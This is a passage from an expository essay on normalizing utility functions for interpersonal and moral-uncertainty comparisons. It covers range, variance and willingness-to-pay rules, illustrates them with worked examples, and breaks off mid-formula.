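Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems that differ on which options should count. Both start from the vNM axioms, a strong Pareto principle and anonymity. Arrow also assumed that preferences about unavailable options are irrelevant, and that removing an option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. No rule satisfies all five conditions. Weakening the condition on removing options gives the first theorem, in which the zero–one rule is applied to the available options. Weakening the condition on unavailable options instead gives the second, in which the rule is applied to all possible options. Under either weakened condition, an option still makes no difference if each person finds it as good as some lottery over the others, even if the lottery is different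 for each person. T is not such an option, and if it is possible but not available, the friend should choose P by the first theorem and Q by the second.

The kindergarten example is a strong objection to using only the available options. If x and y are the only options, every child's range is the difference between them, and x wins 4 to 1. With two options, this version of the rule is a majority vote among those who have a preference. It would also treat Adam's disgust at tomato soup and Eve's mild fondness for it as equally strong. The other version gives the right answer about the children. If losing a toy lowers a child's utility by a thousandth of the difference between dying and getting 1,001 toys, the four children together lose 0.004 under y, while the fifth gains almost 1.

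But we can only use all possible options if we know what they are. In Yves Sprumont's 2019 version, the ranking depends on a set of relevant outcomes that someone has to supply. Peitler and Schlag object that a planner could justify almost any decision by choosing this set. Their own second rule has a similar problem if it is unclear which options are possible, since Ben can always imagine something worse for Ana.

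A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also complained that the rule lets extremely remote possibilities determine what we do. Another replied that the post measures the range of expected utility across the policies the agent could actually follow. The best and worst possible outcomes would then matter only as far as the agent could make them likely. This makes the extremes less remote, but the range still includes policies the agent would never consider, including very destructive ones.

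### Utilities without limits

If an agent's utilities lack an upper or lower limit, there is no range to divide by. Suppose Ben could get any number of copies of Q, and n copies were worth 5n to him. If we allowed up to n copies, his range would be 5n, and his preference for one copy of Q over P would have a strength of 4/(5n). This is 0.8 with a limit of one copy, 0.08 with ten, and 0.0008 with a thousand. As we raised the limit, his weight in the choice between P and Q would approach zero, while Ana's would stay at 1. If neither agent's utilities had a limit, the result would depend on which limits we chose for each.

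Brandl avoids the problem by assuming that utilities are bounded, and the theorems of Börgers and Choo and of Karni and Weymark apply only when there are finitely many options. There is some reason to assume a bound. If Ben's utilities were unlimited, we could construct a lottery with infinitely many prizes and infinite expected utility, such as a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Any chance of this lottery, however small, would be better than any certain prize, which violates continuity. But an agent who only faces lotteries with finitely many prizes can satisfy the axioms without a bound. Total utilitarianism, for example, has no bound if there is no limit to how many people could exist. We can't use the zero–one rule to compare it with other theories unless we add a limit that isn't part of the theory.

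### Dividing everything into two classes

Even when every function is bounded, some agents have much more influence than others. *Statistical normalization methods* gives the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her utilitarianism ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

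Suppose we count a happy life as 1 and a life of agony as −1, so that utilitarianism has a range of 20 billion. If the lie saves four happy lives, it gains 4 out of 20 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the range. On the absolutist theory, the lie loses the entire range. When we weight each amount by Sophie's confidence in the theory, the expected loss is 0.01 and the expected gain is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The loss is about 50 million times as large, so she shouldn't lie unless doing so would save about 200 million people. She shouldn't lie to save her family even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

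This happens because the absolutist theory puts all options into two classes, so its full range is at stake whenever it ranks one option above another. Utilitarianism distinguishes many levels between its extremes, so almost every real decision involves only a tiny part of its range. Ana has a milder version of the same advantage. Her full range is at stake whenever she prefers one of the original four options to another, but Ben's is at stake only between Q and R.

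A theory that bans lying absolutely implies that lying is the worst thing by its own standards. It doesn't imply that lying, if the theory is true, is as bad as replacing ten billion happy lives with ten billion lives of agony would be if utilitarianism is true. Sophie would have to accept that the two are equally bad to refuse to lie, and that comparison comes from the rule, not from either theory. So one can't defend the rule by replying that it only applies what the absolute ban already implies.

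Lockhart's version gives a better answer in this case. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, each theory has a range of 1 in that decision. Lying then has an expected value of 0.99 and telling the truth has 0.01, so she should lie. But suppose she could also kill a thousand people without lying. The range for utilitarianism would now be a thousand lives, so saving her family would be worth only 0.99 × 4/1,000, or about 0.004. This is less than 0.01, so she would have to tell the truth, and the decision would again have changed because of an option she would never choose.

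Lockhart's version also can't treat a decision as more important under one theory than under another. If the only choice is between lying and telling the truth, utilitarianism has the same influence on the choice whether the lie would save a family or spare someone a headache. Under this version, lying would be wrong for someone who is 60% confident in the absolutist theory and 40% confident in utilitarianism, even if the lie saved a billion lives.

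### Why equalize the extremes?

Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both objected that using the best and worst options to set the scale is arbitrary. Sen pointed out that we could instead give everyone's worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1, which seems just as symmetrical. Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalize the difference between the average and the best.

We can partly answer them with the redundancy axiom. If we add an exact duplicate of R, the zero–one rule gives the same result, because the duplicate doesn't change anyone's best or worst utility. But the duplicate raises the sum of Ana's original utilities from 2 to 3 and leaves Ben's at 8, so Sen's alternative would now give Ana less weight. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five normalizations and finds that duplicates never affect the zero–one rule but can affect the other four. If two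 descriptions of an option differ only in something nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, it seems wrong for the decision to depend on whether we count them as one option or two.

A geometrical argument also supports equal ranges. *Statistical normalization methods* measures an agent's influence by how far its utility function is from one that gives every option the same value. If we measure this distance by the largest gap at any single option, the nearest constant function lies halfway between the agent's lowest and highest utilities. For Ben, its value is 2.5, which is 2.5 away from his utilities for both Q and R. The distance is always half the range, so giving agents equal influence means giving them equal ranges. But this measure ignores all but the most extreme options, so the argument assumes what Sen and Sepielli questioned.

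The redundancy axiom is a better reason for giving every agent the same range. It requires the planner to make trade-offs consistently when people's preferences change, and anonymity then makes the weights equal. But this doesn't show that Ana's and Ben's preferences span equal amounts. Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, without claiming that a planner ought to accept them, and leave open whether real planners choose that way.

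## Giving every agent the same variance

Under the zero–one rule, an agent's influence depends only on its best and worst options. We could instead use a measure of how widely its utilities are spread over all the options. The most common one is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Variance normalization replaces an agent's utility function u with

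z(x) = [u(x) − m] / σ,

where m is the mean of u over the option set and σ is its standard deviation. Every agent's variance is then 1. Subtracting m lowers every option's total by the same amount, so we can skip that step. If an agent is indifferent between all the options, σ is zero and we leave its function alone.

Ana's utilities have a mean of 0.5 and each differs from it by 0.5, so her standard deviation is 0.5. Ben's utilities have a mean of 2. His utilities for P, Q, R and S differ from the mean by 1, 3, 2 and 0, so his variance is (1 + 9 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5 and his standard deviation is about 1.87.

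| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, divided by 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben, divided by 1.87 | 0.53 | 2.67 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Total | 2.53 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.07 |

Q wins narrowly, because the rule in effect multiplies Ana's function by about 3.74, and P needs a multiplier above 4 to win. Ben does better than under the zero–one rule because most of his range comes from Q and his other three options are fairly close in utility, whereas Ana's options are all at one extreme or the other.

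### Equal say

William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue for this rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They focus on people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They judge each rule by a principle of equal say, which requires that theories someone is equally confident in have equal influence over her decisions. The aim is to stay neutral about which theory is right. If someone is very confident in a theory, whatever it is, the rule shouldn't generally recommend options that are very bad according to that theory.

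They compare six rules, including Sepielli's suggestion (max-mean) and one that is equivalent to Sen's when everyone has the same number of options (mean-min).

| Rule | What it makes equal | Ana | Ben | Ana's multiplier | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 1 | 5 | 5 | P |
| Max-mean | Best minus mean | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | P |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | P and Q tie |
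| Variance | Standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.87 | 3.74 | Q |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two options picked at random | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | P and Q tie |
| Mean deviation from the median | Average gap between an option and the median | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Q |

To choose between these rules, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord first consider four shapes a theory can have. We can illustrate each with ten options and utilities from 0 to 1.

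- A bipolar theory puts five options at 0 and five at 1. An example is the view that violating rights is wrong and everything else is permissible, with little difference between one violation and another.
- An outlier theory puts one option at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1. Utilitarianism with very distant upper and lower limits is roughly like this.
- A top-heavy theory puts nine options at 1 and one at 0.
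- A bottom-heavy theory puts nine options at 0 and one at 1.

The next table shows the distance between each theory's best and worst options after we rescale its utilities so that the quantity in the column heading equals 1.

| | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | Mean absolute difference | Mean deviation from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outlier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 10 |
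| Top-heavy | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Bottom-heavy | 1 | 1.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 10 |

The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, so it seems they should have equal influence. Max-mean makes the top-heavy theory's range nine times as large as the bottom-heavy theory's, and mean-min does the opposite. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject both rules for this reason. They also see no case for treating unlikely but extremely good outcomes differently from unlikely but extremely bad ones.

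Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on these rules, suggests a possible reason in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The mean is what an agent can expect from acting at random, and the maximum is what it gets from acting as well as possible. Max-mean therefore equalizes how much each theory could gain from good decisions instead of random ones. Armstrong finds it the most appealing of the rules he considers, although he thinks the zero–one rule has better formal properties.

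The zero–one rule gives the bipolar and outlier theories the same range, which is why Sophie couldn't lie to save her family. The last three rules in the table give the bipolar theory a smaller range than the outlier theory. But whether Sophie may lie under variance normalization depends on the spread of her options. If half of them involve lying, she should lie to save four people only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value across her options is below about 200 lives.

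We can't tell from examples like these which of the last three rules is best. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they have no clear intuitions about it, so they offer two formal arguments.

### Distance from indifference

The first argument measures an agent's influence by the distance from its function to the nearest constant one, as the geometrical argument for equal ranges does. If we multiply Ana's function by 0.1, 0.01 and so on, this distance and her influence on the total both shrink towards zero. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe making the distances equal as giving all theories equal credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

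If P and Q are the only options, we can draw this on a graph, with the utility of P on the horizontal axis and the utility of Q on the vertical axis. Ana is at (1, 0) and Ben is at (1, 5). The constant functions form a diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Ana is about 0.71 from the line and Ben is about 2.83 from it, so multiplying Ana's function by 4 puts them at equal distances.

With n options, the graph has n dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from u to the function that gives every option the value c is

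√Σ[u(x) − c]².

To find the nearest constant function, we differentiate the sum inside the square root with respect to c and set the result to zero. This gives −2Σ[u(x) − c] = 0, so c is the mean, m. The shortest distance is therefore

√Σ[u(x) − m]² = σ√n.

The paper equates this distance with the standard deviation, but the distance is √n times the standard deviation, where n is the number of options. With four options, it is twice the standard deviation, so it is 1 for Ana and about 3.74 for Ben. The missing factor doesn't matter if everyone's function covers the same number of options, because giving everyone the same distance then gives everyone the same variance.

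We get a different rule if we measure distance differently. Suppose we add up the absolute gaps, |u(x) − c|. Raising c slightly moves it closer to every utility above it and further from every utility below it, so the sum is smallest when as many utilities lie above c as below it, which makes c the median. The distance is then 2 for Ana and 6 for Ben, and the argument supports equalizing the mean deviation from the median. If we use only the largest gap, we get the zero–one rule, as we saw earlier.

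These three distances belong to an infinite family. We can raise each gap to some power, add the results, and take the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the sum of the gaps, a power of 2 gives the ordinary distance, and the result approaches the largest gap as the power increases. With a power of 3, Ana's multiplier would be about 4.08 and P would win.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that ordinary distance is the only one in the family that treats all directions equally, so we can rotate the graph without changing any distances. They accept that preferring it on these grounds is partly a matter of mathematical taste. The preference makes sense in a room, where no direction is special, but each axis of our graph represents an option, so rotating the graph mixes the utilities of different options. It isn't clear why a measure of influence should be unaffected by that. The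 argument gives some reason to reject max-mean and mean-min, which don't match any distance in the family, but a weaker reason to prefer variance to the other rules.

### The value of a small vote

The second argument comes from voting theory, which measures a voter's power by the chance that her vote will decide an election if all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Suppose the friend has already added up the utilities of many other agents, whose preferences we know nothing about, to get a total S. The friend then gives Ana a small weight p, so the new total is (1 − p)S + pu. Ana influences the result only if this changes which option comes first. When p is small, we need only consider changes between two options, because three options are much less likely than two to be almost tied for first place.

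Suppose Ana prefers x to y, but S puts y ahead. Adding her utilities puts x ahead if

S(y) − S(x) < [p/(1 − p)] × [u(x) − u(y)].

When p is small, the right-hand side is close to zero, so if the distribution of S is smooth, the chance that y's lead is small enough is roughly proportional to u(x) − u(y).

For example, suppose the lead of P over Q is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. Giving Ana a weight of 1% moves the lead about 0.01 towards P, which changes the winner with probability about 0.001. Giving Ben the same weight moves it about 0.04 towards Q, which changes the winner with probability about 0.004. Averaged over all pairs of options, each agent's chance of changing the outcome is proportional to its mean absolute difference. Equalizing these chances therefore gives the mean absolute difference rule, under which P and Q tie.

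But this measure of influence ignores how much each decision matters. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that much more is at stake for utilitarianism in a decision about whether a million people die than in one about whether to prick someone with a pin. They therefore multiply the chance of changing the outcome by how much better the new outcome is for the agent. In our example, Ana gains 1 if her vote puts P ahead, so her expected gain is about 0.001. Ben gains 4 if his vote puts Q ahead, so his expected gain is about 0.016. Ben's expected gain is 16 times Ana's because his gap is four times as large, which makes his vote four times as likely to change the outcome and four times as valuable when it does.

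The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. To average the squared gap over all pairs, we can write it as

[u(x) − u(y)]² = [u(x) − m]² + [u(y) − m]² − 2[u(x) − m][u(y) − m].

The first two terms each average σ². The last averages zero, because the distances above and below the mean cancel. The average squared gap is therefore 2σ², which is 0.5 for Ana and 7 for Ben, so equalizing expected gains means equalizing variances.

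This argument requires comparing gains of 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben, although their units aren't comparable. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord respond that we should measure gains on the same normalized scales we use to make the decision. They prove that, under their assumptions, only variance normalization then gives every theory the same expected gain. This makes the rule consistent, but it doesn't show that a normalized unit matters as much to Ana as to Ben. The chance of changing the outcome is a probability, so we can compare it between agents without comparing their gains. This is some reason to prefer the mean absolute difference rule, though it leaves out something that seems relevant to influence.

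Both versions also assume that we know very little about the other agents. They assume that no option is more likely than any other to be an agent's favourite, and that the chance that an option is available doesn't depend on which others are available. But in the friend's case, Ana faces only Ben, and we know that they disagree about P and Q. Variance normalization gives each of them equal say when they face an unknown group, but here Ben gets his favourite option and Ana gets one of her two least favourite.

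According to Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt also showed that variance normalization gives agents less reason to misrepresent their preferences in some circumstances where they don't know what the others want. Armstrong says he didn't fully understand this result or what equal variance means.

### Copies and irrelevant distinctions

Suppose someone proposes a second version of Q, which is exactly as good as the first for both Ana and Ben.

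| | Four options | With a copy of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Ben's standard deviation | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| Total for P | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Total for Q | 2.67 | 2.43 |

P now wins because the copy puts another option at the top of Ben's range, which increases his standard deviation and so reduces his influence. Ana could therefore get her way by suggesting another version of the option she is trying to avoid. This wouldn't help her under the zero–one rule.

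Variance normalization also doesn't solve the earlier problem of options that nobody would choose. If we add T, which is worth −1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, Ana's multiplier falls from 3.74 to about 2.48. Q was already winning, so the friend still chooses it, but in another case a change like this could alter the choice.

Armstrong's related objection is that the variance can change when we distinguish between situations that everyone considers equivalent. He computes the variance over policies, which specify what to do in each situation that might arise. For example, suppose the friend will choose between P, Q, R and S tomorrow if it is dry, and between two books for Ben if it rains. Rain and dry weather are equally likely. Ben likes one book 1.6 units more than the other, and Ana doesn't care about the books.

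There are eight policies, because the friend can combine any of the four options with either book. The variance of expected utility across these policies is 0.0625 for Ana and 1.035 for Ben. Ana's multiplier is about 4.07, so the friend should choose P if it is dry.

Now suppose we distinguish morning rain from afternoon rain, which are equally likely, and let the friend plan a book for each. Nobody cares when it rains, but there are now 16 policies. In some, Ben gets the better book if it rains in the morning and the worse one if it rains in the afternoon. These policies have middling results for him, so his variance falls to 0.955. Ana's multiplier falls to about 3.91, and the friend should now choose Q if it is dry.

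This happens because each situation contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its probability, and (1/4)² + (1/4)² is less than (1/2)². The maximum, minimum and mean depend on the probabilities themselves, so this distinction doesn't affect the range, max-mean or mean-min rules. Armstrong considers this a serious problem for the variance and mean absolute difference rules. If we used either rule, we couldn't safely ignore details such as whether a distant star looks slightly redder than expected.

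But the objection depends on computing the variance over whole policies. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to compute it within each decision and then average over the decisions that someone might face, weighted by their probabilities. Ben's average is then 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 2.07 and Ana's is 0.125, so Ana's multiplier is about 4.07 whether or not we distinguish morning rain from afternoon rain. This avoids the problem with rain, but we still have to decide how to count two versions of Q in the same decision.

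### Where the weights come from

So far, we have given every option equal weight. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) responds to the problem of copies by adding a measure over options, which represents how much of the space of possibilities each option takes up. Dividing an option into two versions then divides its weight too, so Q and its copy get 1/8 each, while P, R and S keep 1/4 each. Ben's standard deviation is 1.87 again, and Q wins. Tarsney (2019) discusses the same problem for the Borda rule, which scores options by how many others they beat. MacAskill also proposed a measure for that rule.

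Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this works when we describe an existing option more finely, but not when a new, equally good option becomes available. The new option has its own weight, so it increases the total weight of options like Q. If P, R and S share the remaining weight equally, P wins whenever options like Q have more than 32.5% of the total. If there are five equally weighted options and two are versions of Q, those two have 40% of the weight, so P wins.

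Gustafsson's example assumes that we use only the available options. If we used all possible options, the second version of Q would already be among them, so its becoming available wouldn't affect the variance. But we would then need a weight for every possible option.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she assigns before considering any evidence. With her current probabilities, the scales would change as she learned things and made decisions. She might then choose an option knowing that, once she had chosen it, she would wish she had chosen another. A fundamental prior avoids this problem because it doesn't change.

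Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on probabilities she held before she had any evidence. Citing Pivato, he also objects that the measure is an ad hoc addition the theory needs in order to work. The measure does have a purpose besides fixing the problem of copies, since we can't define a variance over infinitely many options without one. But many different measures would serve that purpose, and they would lead to different decisions.

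When we compare people, it is also unclear whose prior to use. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that disagreement about probabilities already creates a problem for combining people's preferences. When people disagree this way, a combined ranking can't in general both be coherent and respect everyone's preferences, so we have to choose a single set of probabilities anyway. But for Ana and Ben, that choice also determines how much each person's preferences count, even if they agree about every probability that matters to them.

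A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested weighting policies by the chance that a randomly chosen theory would prefer them. If we do this with Ana and Ben, and divide Ana's share equally between P and R, Q has a weight of 1/2 and P and R have 1/4 each. Ana's multiplier is then about 4.56, so P wins. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies variance normalization to artificial agents that learn by trial and error, and uses the distribution of states an agent can encounter under its policy. The weights then depend on how the agent behaves, which depends on the weights.

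A measure also lets us apply the rule to some agents whose utilities have no limit. Suppose again that Ben can get any number of Qs and that n of them are worth 5n to him. If getting n of them has a weight of 1/2ⁿ, his standard deviation is about 7.1. If each weight is instead 90% of the one before, his standard deviation is about 47, so his influence is less than a sixth as large. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord count variance normalization's ability to handle many unlimited theories as an advantage over the zero–one rule. But we can't determine from Ben's preferences how quickly the weights should shrink.

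Another commenter preferred variance because we can estimate it from a random sample of policies, whereas finding the best and worst policies may require searching through far too many. This could be a good reason to use the rule, although the sample still has to come from some distribution.

### One decision or many

A narrow rule normalizes utilities separately for each decision, while a broad rule uses the same scales for all of them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad version of variance normalization. They show that every narrow rule of the kind they consider can lead to cycles. This is because, with only two options, each of these rules reduces to a majority vote weighted by the probability of each theory, as the zero–one rule does.

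Suppose someone has 40% confidence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. She chooses B over A because theories with a total probability of 70% rank B higher. She chooses C over B because theories with a total probability of 70% rank C higher. But she then chooses A over C, because theories with a total probability of 60% rank A higher.

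Gustafsson raises a different problem for narrow rules. Suppose someone has 50% confidence in each of two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise her confidence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option is worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other, while the safe option is worth 4 on both. A narrow rule again follows the more probable theory, so she will choose the risky option whichever theory the argument supports.

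But each theory implies that this is a bad plan. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of supporting the other. The risky option then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, while the safe option is worth 4. The same is true of the second theory. So someone who follows the rule chooses a plan that is worse according to both theories, and we can show this without comparing their scales.

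A broad rule can avoid this. If we average over both possible decisions, the two theories have the same variance and the original numbers already share a scale, so she chooses the safe option each time. But the rule relies on a decision she knows she will no longer face. Gustafsson thinks options she can no longer reach shouldn't affect what she does now.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer the narrow version. To use a broad version, we would need to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options, and they doubt that anyone could. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that a broad version is harder to use, but say they are trying to describe what it is correct to do, not to give a procedure people can follow. The choice matters for Ana and Ben. If only P and Q are available, the narrow version makes them tie, but a broad version makes Q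 win if we assume that the original four options are representative of everything the friend might choose between.

### Fairness to people and to theories

Lockhart defended his version of the zero–one rule by comparing it with democracy, in which every vote counts equally however strongly voters feel. Sepielli objected that we can be unfair to people but not to theories, so we do no wrong by giving little influence to a theory that implies little is at stake. Having too little confidence in the theory would be a separate mistake.

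MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this objection when there is a fact about how the theories' stakes compare. They give theories equal say only when there is no such fact, and argue that we then can't object that one theory has higher stakes than another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord normalize two theories together if they already share a scale, so that a theory with more at stake keeps its greater influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything from equal say about how theories really compare.

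The best argument for giving theories equal say is that someone who is almost certain of a theory has reason, apart from fairness, to avoid a method that nearly always overrules it. But this supports only a limit on how much an unlikely theory can influence her, and several of the rules could provide one. It doesn't show that the limit should depend on the variance, or which measure we should use to compute the variance.

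Ana and Ben are people, so the friend can be unfair to them. If we don't know whose preferences are stronger, giving them equal influence seems reasonable. But if we had good evidence that Ana barely cared which option she got, it would be less clear that fairness required this.

Equal variance also may not be the right way to give people equal influence. Suppose we weight 10,000 options equally, and someone wants one of them but is indifferent between the rest. Variance normalization makes the gap between that option and the others about 100, compared with a gap of 2 for someone like Ana, who likes half the options and dislikes the other half equally. The first person therefore has 50 times as much influence as Ana when that option is at stake, but none over choices between the other 9,999. This might be fair if the friend were making thousands of decisions, but if the friend makes only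 one, and it involves that option, the first person gives up nothing in return for the extra influence.

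## Giving a share of resources the same value for everyone

Ranges and variances depend on every option in a set, including options that nobody would choose. We could instead set each agent's scale by how much it would gain from a little more of something that everyone can use, such as money or time. Let λ be the utility that an agent would get from one extra unit of this resource. The rule replaces the agent's utility function u with

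u(x) / λ,

so one extra unit is worth 1 to everyone. The difference between two options is then roughly the number of units the agent would pay to get one instead of the other. If we multiply u by 10, λ also becomes ten times as large, so the result doesn't change.

An agent choosing for itself can use λ without comparing its utility with anyone else's. Friedman and Sákovics argue that someone deciding whether to spend $100 on champagne should recall how much utility he gets from money, and buy the champagne only if it brings at least as much utility as he gives up by spending the $100.

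### Desire and wealth

Suppose the friend also has a budget to share out, and an extra 1% of it is worth 0.02 to Ana and 0.10 to Ben.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, divided by 0.02 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ben, divided by 0.10 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Ben when richer, divided by 0.05 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Total when Ben is richer | 70 | 100 | 50 | 40 |

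P wins 60 to 50 at first. The last two rows show what happens if Ben becomes richer. Suppose his utility is his number for the chosen option plus 10 ln h, where h is his holdings as a percentage of the budget. If his holdings equal the budget, h is 100, and another 1% of the budget adds about 10/100 = 0.10. If his holdings double, another 1% adds only about 0.05, and Q wins 100 to 70.

Ben's utility function is the same in both cases, and he would accept the same gambles over the four options. He would pay more for Q only because he would miss the money less, so the rule measures his wealth as well as how much he wants Q.

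Some economists in practice give a share of resources the same value for everyone. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes schemes in which people vote on public policy by bidding money. He objects that a wealthy minority can buy the policy it prefers, since rich people tend to get less utility from each extra dollar.

Using 1% of each person's own wealth as the unit would remove the effect of wealth only for people whose utility is logarithmic. Ben is one of them, since 1% of his wealth is worth about 0.10 to him however much he owns. But if each extra pound is always worth the same to Ana, 1% of her wealth is worth more to her as she gets richer, so her preferences would count for less.

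Even Ben doesn't have a single price for Q. Dividing 4 by 0.10 suggests that he would pay 40% of the budget to get Q instead of P. But each further payment lowers his utility by more than the last, so before his holdings double he would pay at most 33%. If he already had Q, he would need 49% of the budget to accept P instead. Using the value of one small unit avoids this ambiguity, but it only approximates what he would do when the stakes are large.

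### How a theory can run out of money

A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving $1 the same value on every moral theory, which they thought would produce saner behaviour than the zero–one rule. Someone objected in a reply that the value of $1 depends only on an agent's current circumstances, so two almost identical utility functions could get very different weights. The first commenter answered that most real decisions are also about small changes to current circumstances, and that diminishing returns connect the value of the next dollar to the value of larger sums.

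The commenter then noticed a sign error. A theory gains weight as it receives more resources, as Ben did when he became richer. The proposal had seemed self-correcting because the theory was assumed to lose weight instead. Suppose a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money we spend on it. If we spend less on it, each extra dollar adds more utility, so the rule gives the theory less weight and we spend even less. The commenter concluded that such a theory could end up with no money, even though the marginal utility of a dollar would then be infinite.

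Whether this happens depends on how probable the theories are. Suppose there are two such theories, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and they currently receive shares s₁ and s₂ of our money. An extra unit is worth 1/s₁ to one and 1/s₂ to the other, so we multiply their utilities by s₁ and s₂. We then choose new shares x₁ and x₂ to maximize

p₁s₁ ln x₁ + p₂s₂ ln x₂.

The best shares are in the ratio p₁s₁ to p₂s₂, so each time we repeat the calculation, the ratio between the shares is multiplied by p₁/p₂. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% and we start from an even split, the shares become 60 and 40, then 69 and 31, and after ten rounds 98 and 2. If the theories are equally probable, the lower weight of the theory with the smaller share exactly cancels the higher value of a dollar under that theory, so the split never changes, even if it starts at 99 to 1.

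We could stop the process by setting the scales once and never updating them, but the result would depend on the split we used to set them. An even split leads to shares of 60 and 40, while a split of 90 to 10 leads to about 93 and 7. The commenter still thought the rule was sane for a system learning someone's values, but not for someone unsure which moral theory is right.

### Paying in utility

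In a 2019 follow-up, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets several other normalizations in terms of payment. He imagines that an agent can pay some of its utility to move from one outcome to another, then divides the agent's utility function by the most it would pay.

For the zero–one rule, the agent gives up resources to take control from a nemesis who would choose the option the agent likes least. Ben would give up 5 units, because his nemesis would choose R and he would choose Q, while Ana would give up 1. For max-mean, the agent gives up resources to take control from someone choosing at random, and for mean-min, to replace its nemesis with someone choosing at random. The mean absolute difference is the average amount it would give up to swap the worse of two randomly chosen options for the better. Variance normalization doesn't fit this pattern, because it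 squares the differences. A difference of 4 units counts sixteen times as much as a difference of 1, although the agent would give up only four times as much to get the better option.

An agent might also give something up to move from the default outcome to complete control. An earlier post, *Gains from trade*, calls the resulting rule the mutual worth bargaining solution. In its example, a leaf-lover gets a single leaf by default, but could turn all the resources of a galaxy into leaves if it controlled the other party, the New Republic. The rule therefore divides the leaf-lover's utilities by an enormous number, and the New Republic almost completely determines the result. The post accepts that this reflects the parties' relative power. As with money, an agent that already has more gets more influence.

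One reader of Armstrong's follow-up asked what it means to pay utility. Ben can't hand over utility, and he would never choose to have less of it overall. Another reader replied that an agent pays by accepting something bad outside the game to get something better within it. People often describe such payments in dollars, which assumes that utility is roughly proportional to money over the relevant range.

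This explains what a payment by one agent means, but it doesn't provide a common unit. If we measure the payment in Ben's own utility, "Ben would pay 5 units" only repeats that his range is 5. If we measure it in resources, dividing each agent's range by the utility of one small unit, we get a different rule from the zero–one rule. At first, moving from the worst option to the best counts as 50 units for both Ana (1/0.02) and Ben (5/0.10), so both rules multiply Ana's function by 5. When Ben becomes richer, the move counts as 100 units for him. The resource rule then gives his preferences twice the weight, while the zero–one rule leaves their weight unchanged.

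### Equal budgets instead of equal units

The commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also suggested giving each of two theories half of our resources for now and leaving most of the negotiation until we know more about how to combine them. Five people with different values might run an organization in a similar way.

If the parties can trade, they may never need to compare their utilities. Each party could get an equal budget of tokens that are useful only for buying goods, with prices adjusting until the parties want to buy exactly what is available. Each party then buys its favorite bundle among those it can afford. Multiplying one party's utility function by 10 doesn't change which bundle that is, so prices and everyone's purchases stay the same.

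Suppose there is a case of wine and a wheel of cheese, both divisible. The wine is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and the cheese is worth 1 to each of them. Each person gets one token. At prices of 4/3 for the wine and 2/3 for the cheese, Ana spends her token on three quarters of the wine. Ben buys the rest of the wine for 1/3 and the cheese for 2/3. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 doesn't change this division, but it would give Ben everything if the friend were maximizing the sum of utilities.

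Neither prefers the other's bundle, since each could have bought it. Ana gets a utility of 2.25 from her bundle and would get 1.75 from Ben's. Ben gets 1.5 from either. Each comparison uses only one person's utility function.

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that we can find such a market's outcome by solving a single maximization problem. If party i has a budget of Bᵢ and receives the bundle xᵢ, the outcome maximizes

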